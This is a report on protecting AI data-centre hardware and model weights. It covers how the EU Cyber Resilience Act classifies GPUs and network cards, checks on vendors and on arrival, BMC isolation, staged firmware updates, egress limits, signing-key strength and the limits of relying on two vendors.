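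The duty begins only when the manufacturer knows that someone has exploited the flaw. If it had been in force when attackers used the MegaRAC flaw, AMI would have had a day to report the attacks after learning of them. The duty would not have covered the 2026 flaws in ConnectX and BlueField, because there were no known attacks. It also would not have covered GPUBreach or GPUThor, because researchers demonstrated both on machines they were entitled to test.

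In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter to the early reporting of flaws. They argued that governments would collect details of unfixed flaws, which intelligence agencies might use or hackers might steal. The final Act lets national authorities delay passing on a sensitive report, so fewer people see it, but the authority that first receives it still learns of the flaw.

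### How the Act classifies AI hardware

The Act covers products that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A GPU connects to a server over PCIe, so it should qualify even without its own network connection. The duty to fix flaws is the same for every product, but those in the Act's "important" classes need stricter checks before sale.

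| Product | Likely class | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| GPU or other accelerator | Ordinary | The manufacturer |
| Network card | Important, class I | The manufacturer if it follows recognised standards, otherwise an outside organisation |
| Switch | Important, class I | The same |
| Security chip | Class I, or class II if it resists tampering | For class II, an outside organisation |
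| Complete AI server | Ordinary | The manufacturer |

A product's main function decides its class. The Act lists network interfaces, switches and processors with security functions, but has no entry for accelerators. Nvidia could argue that a GPU's main function is computing, even though it also has secure boot and signs attestation reports. The authorities might disagree, so that row of the table is the least certain. A complete server does not count as an "important" product just because it contains important parts, such as the eight network cards in a DGX B300.

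As a result, the component that holds model weights in plaintext may get the lightest check. Lawmakers were probably thinking more about home routers and office networks than about AI data centres.

Hardware that a company makes only for its own use appears to be outside the Act, because the company never puts it on the market. That would exclude Amazon's Nitro cards and the Titan chips in Google's own servers. The Act should cover any TPUs that Google sells to customers in the EU.

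### Enforcement and its limits

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the main duties. If Nvidia's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $11.6 billion. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a product from the market. They rarely impose the maximum fine under laws like this, and they might hesitate to stop sales of GPUs that European companies need. But they can fine Nvidia even if its customers can't buy elsewhere, so the GPU shortage protects it less from regulators than from customers.

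Each EU country enforces the Act through its own authorities, which will need staff who can assess firmware. Preparations have been uneven. ENISA's reporting platform was not yet operating on 29 June 2026, less than three months before companies had to use it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from a year earlier. Greenbone sells security software and has an interest in alarming these producers, but the survey came from the Linux Foundation's research arm and OpenSSF, a group that works on open-source security.

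The phrase "without delay" will also need interpretation, since it doesn't specify a number of days. Dell took months to announce Nvidia's network-card flaws. An authority could consider that too slow, while Dell could reply that it had to test the firmware on many server models. Until such cases are decided, buyers won't know how much faster their fixes should arrive.

### What a small buyer gets

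A European university that buys one server with eight GPUs in 2028 would have no influence over Nvidia and little over the company that assembled the server.

| | S.A.F.E. | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the university has to do | Find a report on its exact firmware version | Nothing, though it can complain to an authority |
| What it can learn | Which flaws reviewers found and how severe they are | Which flaws the manufacturer has fixed, and any attacks that affect it |
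| Does an outsider read the code? | Yes, within the agreed scope | Usually not for a GPU or a server |
| Does the vendor have to issue fixes? | No | Yes, for at least five years in most cases |
| If the vendor refuses | The university can only buy something else | An authority can fine the vendor |

The Act will probably help the university more, because it requires no bargaining and covers every part of the server. The university would learn more about the firmware's quality from a S.A.F.E. report, but only if Nvidia published one. If the university rented its GPUs instead, the cloud provider would receive the manufacturer's updates and warnings, and the university would depend on the provider to act on them.

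Buyers outside the EU may also benefit, because once Nvidia has fixed a flaw for Europe, it has little reason to withhold the update elsewhere. But those buyers could not complain to a European authority if an update came late, and a vendor could still end support for them sooner than for buyers in the EU.

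## Vetting vendors and updating firmware in practice

The Cyber Resilience Act will oblige vendors to issue fixes, but a fix protects a server only after the owner installs it. The owner also has to choose the hardware, check it on arrival and decide what it may connect to. Three NIST publications give guidance on much of this work. SP 800-161 covers choosing and supervising suppliers. SP 800-193 sets out how firmware should resist unauthorised changes, detect them and recover from them. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* explains that SP 800-193 applies to network controllers and GPUs as well as boot firmware. SP 1800-34 shows how to check that a new computer contains the parts its maker installed.

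NIST wrote all three for computers in general. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) counts threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that AI data centres face, but notes that these sites still lack established security standards of their own.

### What to ask for before buying

A buyer's leverage is greatest before it signs the contract, so that is the time to ask for evidence.

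| What to request | What the buyer learns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of components and firmware suppliers | Whether the next flaw in shared code affects this server | How the server maker configured that code |
| An outside review, with its scope and the firmware's hash | Which code someone other than the vendor has read | Anything released since |
| Dates of the server maker's past fixes | How long it takes to pass on other companies' fixes | How it will treat the next one |
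| The date when security updates end | When the hardware will need replacing | How quickly fixes will arrive until then |
| Reference values and tools for checking them | Whether the buyer can verify the firmware itself | Whether genuine firmware has flaws |
| The signing method and rollback protection | Whether an attacker could forge firmware or reinstall an old version | How well the vendor guards its key |

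A buyer can work out some of this without the vendor's help, for example by comparing the dates of Dell's and Nvidia's notices about the same flaw. It can also compare how much each card's firmware does. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) describes fbnic, a network card that Meta designed for its own servers after years of trouble with vendors' cards. Its firmware accepts fewer than ten kinds of command while running, compared with more than 170 for a typical vendor's card, because Meta moved most of the work into an open-source driver. This leaves fewer places for a flaw like the two in ConnectX's command interface.

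SP 800-161 also recommends ranking suppliers by how much damage their failure would cause and requiring their subcontractors to accept the same security terms. A server maker with several competitors is more likely than Nvidia to agree to such terms.

Buyers have to request some hardware features years ahead. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, calls for contracts to require accelerators that can block the host's access to their memory without relying on the CPU. Nvidia's Blackwell can't do this. A chip maker has to include such a feature before it sends the design to the factory, so only a buyer that Nvidia or AMD consults about future chips can ask for it in time.

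### Checks on arrival

NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes an automatic test for every new machine. The test confirms that secure boot is on and that the machine has a working Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. It then compares the parts in the machine with the Platform Certificate, a signed list of the parts the manufacturer installed. A reseller that adds or swaps parts should supply a certificate for its own changes.

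NSA advises running the test on an isolated network, in case the machine is already compromised. The contract should let the buyer return any machine that fails. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022, SP 1800-34) shows how to build such a test from commercial and open-source tools.

The test should catch a counterfeit drive or a swapped network card. It would probably miss an extra chip that doesn't identify itself to the server, and it can't find flaws in genuine firmware. In 2023, the NSA still treated attestation by individual cards as a future technology. Nvidia's GPUs, network cards and DPUs now support it, so a buyer can also record each card's identity on arrival and check its firmware.

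Thiergart and colleagues add physical inspection, including X-rays, and laboratory tests on a sample of accelerators. The tests check that the host can't read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a few chips is enough, because a missing feature would normally affect every chip of that model. Sampling works less well against tampering. If someone has altered one server in a shipment of 1,000, X-raying 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding it. If someone has altered ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 40%.

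The buyer should then install current firmware, since the server may have spent months in warehouses. Operators already keep new machines out of service for other tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of several thousand GPUs where each new or repaired server must pass a stress test for faulty hardware, which takes 2 to 2.5 hours. The security checks could run at the same time.

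### Isolation in use

The network that connects the BMCs needs the most protection, because an intruder there could take over every server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends giving it the same protection as an organisation's most sensitive systems. When NSA and CISA published their BMC guidance in 2023, Neal Ziring of the NSA said that operators frequently overlook these controllers. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the guidance advises operators to put BMCs on a separate network, check routinely for updates, and patch even unused BMCs.

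The IOMMU should also be on and set to restrict each device to the memory it needs. Meta ran many of its servers with the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which doesn't impose that limit. A timing mistake in fbnic's firmware sent occasional writes to the wrong address. According to Gupta and colleagues, the writes landed in valid memory and silently corrupted a storage service's data. When the engineers turned on the IOMMU's checks, the same writes caused visible faults, which helped them find the bug. The bug was accidental, but malicious firmware could deliberately exploit the same lack of restrictions.

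A limit on outgoing traffic can protect model weights even if the firmware inside the network is compromised. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a hardware limit at the boundary of the network that holds the weights. Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second:

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

One network port of a DGX B300 could send the same data in 20 seconds. A limit of one megabit per second would allow roughly 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of output per second, enough for about 600 users reading 50 tokens per second each. This would suit internal research but not a public chatbot with millions of users. The device that enforces the limit also has to be trustworthy, though it can be far simpler than a GPU.

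### An update, step by step

The operator starts by listing every device and its firmware version. Finding the right update takes care. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) warn "GB/B" customers, presumably those with Grace Blackwell or Blackwell systems, to use a separate package. The fix for AMD's MI300X came in a bundle of GPU firmware that Supermicro had to test first.

Next comes a test group. Meta runs 58 hardware tests on new fbnic firmware, in combination with several versions of the driver and Linux kernel, then tries it on a small share of its working servers. If a fault affects a fraction f of servers, a group of n servers will show it at least once with probability

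1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A group of 100 servers has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of servers, but less than a 10% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%.

The operator then drains the server by sending it no new work and either moving its existing work elsewhere or letting it finish. A training job has to save its progress and restart on other machines. If several servers share a network card, the operator has to drain all of them.

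During installation, the device checks the new firmware's signature. Many devices write the firmware to a spare area of storage so that a power failure doesn't destroy the working copy. Installation can fail without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Version* for the BMC on BlueField cards lists a bug that made the installer skip all BMC updates if the network did not assign an address within five minutes.

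The old firmware, with its flaws, keeps running until a reset loads the new version. Another bug on Nvidia's list could make the BMC's restart fail and leave its new firmware inactive. Meta had a related problem during one urgent update because its monitoring showed only the active version. Engineers couldn't see which servers had the fix installed but not yet running.

After the reset, the operator requests a new attestation report from the device and compares it with the reference values for the new version. This would expose both of Nvidia's bugs, provided the device can attest to the relevant firmware. The server should return to service only after it passes this check and a short stress test.

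The last step is rollback protection. The operator raises the minimum firmware version the device will accept, so an intruder can't reinstall the flawed one. This also stops the operator from reinstalling it, sometimes permanently, so the operator should do this only after the new firmware has run well across the fleet.

### How long a fleet takes, and why operators delay

Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, can take 2% offline at a time and needs two hours for each. It can update 200 at once, so it needs 50 batches, or 100 hours. The number of servers doesn't affect the result:

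total time = hours per server ÷ share offline = 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 hours.

Adding a stress test of 2.5 hours would increase the total to 225 hours, more than nine days.

Updating a real fleet takes longer. Gupta and colleagues report that Meta's normal maintenance system needed about 60 days at best to update 90% of its network cards, and more than 120 days to reach the last ones. The system handled servers in scheduled batches and skipped a whole tray if one server in it was under repair. A new tool that drained workloads from only the servers sharing a card cut one update to less than four weeks. Before a rollout could begin, Meta had to wait for the vendor's fix, which typically took about five months and in one case took a year.

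Updating firmware takes up two hours of computing time per server, about 0.3% of a month's capacity, which is a weaker reason for delay than the risk that the update will break something. Faulty firmware can disable the process needed to repair it. About 3% of Meta's fbnic cards once stopped their servers from starting over the network, but the normal update process needed a network start to install the fix, and recovery took six weeks.

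*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) argues from the theory of distributed computing that servers running different firmware versions could corrupt a training run without any visible error. An operator can avoid this by updating all the servers in a job together, between runs. But a run may last for months, and a known firmware flaw can stay unpatched until it ends.

### Which flaws to fix first

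AI is adding to the number of flaws operators have to fix. Public lists of known flaws were already growing by tens of thousands of entries a year before AI found the mistake in EDK II. Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.

Severity scores are a poor guide on their own because they don't account for how a particular data centre works. The EDK II flaw scores 9.5 and the ConnectX flaws 9.0, but a cloud company whose servers start from their own disks should fix ConnectX first, because its tenants can reach the cards. An AI laboratory that has no outside tenants and reinstalls servers over the network may reasonably fix the EDK II flaw first. Both should have fixed the MegaRAC login flaw before any of these, since attackers were already using it.

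For the rest, an operator can ask who can reach the flaw and what they would gain. A flaw that any tenant can reach is more urgent than one that requires an administrator's password, and a flaw in a BMC or GPU is more urgent than one in a power supply, at least for secrecy. Guo and Tomlinson note that the time between a flaw's publication and its first use has fallen sharply since 2018, so the absence of known attacks is no longer as good a reason to wait.

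A temporary measure can contain a problem while an operator updates its firmware. Meta stopped its memory corruption within weeks by taking the affected page of memory out of use, well before the new firmware had reached every server. Similarly, an operator could stop giving tenants virtual functions until it has updated its ConnectX cards.

### When the update is the danger

A signed update can still be faulty, because the signature shows only that the vendor approved it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers everywhere at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Damage from faulty firmware could be harder to repair, because a card that won't start may need replacing.

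Updating in stages protects well against this kind of accident. If an operator starts with 1% of 10,000 servers, an update that disables every card it reaches affects only 100 servers. Staging protects less well against malicious code, which can behave normally for months. Juniper's customers ran altered firmware for more than three years before Juniper found the change.

Waiting a few weeks before installing a routine update makes sense, because other customers may find a problem first. If attackers are already using a flaw, the operator should test the fix briefly and install it within days, because the certain danger from the old firmware outweighs a possible fault in the new version.

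### The strength of signing keys

An attacker who could work out a vendor's private key from its public key could sign firmware without breaking into the vendor. For RSA, a common type of signature, this means finding the two prime factors of a large number. By 2020, researchers had factored an 829-bit RSA number, using computation that would take one processor core about 2,700 years.

The standard estimate of the work involved shows how much harder longer keys are to break. For a number N, the best published method takes time roughly proportional to

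exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number, or roughly 540,000 core-years. A 2048-bit key takes about 230 billion times as much work as the 829-bit number. A state or company with a million processor cores could in principle break a 1024-bit key in about half a year, so buyers should reject any device that relies on 1024-bit RSA signatures. Keys of 2048 bits or more are still far beyond this method, and theft is a more realistic danger for them, as the loss of Nvidia's Windows certificates showed.

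A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA with keys of any practical length, and the elliptic-curve signatures that many devices use. Nobody is publicly known to have built one. But a server bought now may run for five years or more, and if its read-only start-up code can check only RSA signatures, no update can change that. According to Semiconductor Engineering, S.O.L.I.D. therefore requires production firmware to carry post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers. These can take up several kilobytes instead of a few hundred bytes, which hardly matters for a firmware file of many megabytes.

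### Retirement

Old hardware can leak secrets too. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* lists electronic waste among the ways to reach a model's weights. Drives are the obvious risk, but DPUs and BMCs also store passwords, keys and logs. An operator should erase all of these, or destroy the parts it can't erase, before selling a server or returning a faulty card to the vendor.

It should also remove the device from its list of trusted hardware. A retired GPU keeps its identity key, so it can still sign a genuine attestation report, which someone could pass off as coming from a machine in use. Servers should also be taken off sensitive work when the vendor stops issuing security fixes, even if they still run well.

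### Whether two vendors are safer than one

Buying from a second vendor is common advice for reducing supply-chain risk. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of compromise, independently of the other. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%,

and the chance that both fail is

0.05² = 0.25%.

If both vendors' chips hold the same model weights, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them, so the risk of a leak almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If either vendor's chips can keep the service running alone, a complete outage requires both to fail, so that risk falls to 0.25%. To help detect tampering, an operator could also run the same calculation on both vendors' chips and investigate any difference larger than normal rounding.

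Using products from different suppliers can help secrecy when an attacker has to defeat both in turn. Thiergart and colleagues recommend placing two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between sites. An attacker who breaks the outer encryption then finds only traffic encrypted by the inner device. GPUs can't be layered this way because they have to compute on unencrypted weights.

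Vendors are rarely fully independent, either. HPE and Asus shared the MegaRAC flaw, and TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips. If 2 of each vendor's 5 percentage points of risk come from a shared component that would compromise both at once, the chance that both fail is about 2.1%, more than eight times the 0.25% for fully independent vendors.

### The earlier cases against four controls

In the table below, vetting means the checks an ordinary buyer can make before purchase and on arrival, not a full review of the source code. Isolation includes locked doors, network limits and the IOMMU. Prompt updates count as prevention if a fix would have stopped attacks made after its release.

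| Case | Vetting | Attestation | Isolation | Prompt updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom card, 2010: an overlong user name gave control of the card | Missed | Missed | Limited | Prevented |
| NSA interception, 2010: staff put beacons in equipment during shipping | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012–2015: a changed constant exposed VPN traffic | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed |
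| Equation Group, 2015: altered disk firmware survived reformatting | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed |
| Supermicro reports, 2018, disputed: nobody has produced an altered board | Limited | Missed | Limited | Missed |
| Nvidia's stolen certificates, 2022: Windows accepted one that had expired in 2014 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited |
| MegaRAC, 2025: a forged web request bypassed the login | Missed | Limited | Limited | Prevented |
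| H20 accusation, 2025: China published no technical evidence | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed |
| TEE.fail, 2025: the equipment cost under $1,000 | Missed | Missed | Prevented | Missed |
| GPUBreach, 2026: the attack worked with the IOMMU on | Limited | Missed | Limited | Limited |
| ConnectX and BlueField, 2026: tenants could exploit the flaws | Missed | Limited | Limited | Prevented |
| EDK II, 2026: the mistake was 18 years old | Missed | Limited | Limited | Prevented |

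Updates work best against accidental flaws and do little against deliberate changes. Juniper's own releases, for example, delivered the altered code. Isolation would have helped in almost every case, though usually only by limiting what an attacker could reach or send out. In the Juniper case, isolation could have blocked logins with the secret password but not the decryption of VPN traffic.

Attestation would have prevented none of these attacks. For MegaRAC, ConnectX and EDK II, it could have shown an operator which machines still had the old firmware, if the devices supported it. Vetting has an equally modest record, but it affects how well the other controls work, because a buyer that chose a server maker with slow updates can't install fixes promptly.

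### What is realistic for each kind of buyer

A frontier AI laboratory has to consider attackers with state-level resources. RAND's 2024 report describes five levels of security, the highest of which, SL5, is for defending against the most capable of these attackers. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In its draft, the group asks for diverse suppliers only "where feasible", acknowledging that there are few.

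SL5 would also limit what a laboratory can do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites for running finished models, with fixed software, little connectivity and hardware that passes data in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the five levels to research secrets and warn that some measures may need government help and years of preparation.

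For now, a laboratory can cap the traffic leaving the network that holds its weights, isolate its BMCs, inspect samples of new hardware and ask chip makers for features in future designs. It probably can't read all of its GPUs' firmware, so it should plan for the possibility that a GPU is compromised.

A mid-sized firm with 20 GPU servers can't do laboratory tests or influence chip designs, and X-raying servers would be a poor use of its money. It can choose a server maker with a good record on fixes, require Platform Certificates, and put the BMCs on their own network. It should also subscribe to Nvidia's notices directly instead of waiting for the server maker's. At two hours per server, updating them one at a time would take 40 hours, so the firm could finish within a week. It can also test each update on one server before updating the rest.

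A cloud tenant has to rely on the provider to update the BMC, network card and boot firmware. It can ask whether the provider separates customers by virtual machine or only by container. For sensitive work, it can use confidential mode, set a minimum firmware version and refuse to send data to a GPU that fails attestation. It should also encrypt data before sending it to the network card, and keep its most valuable secrets off rented machines unless it needs them there.
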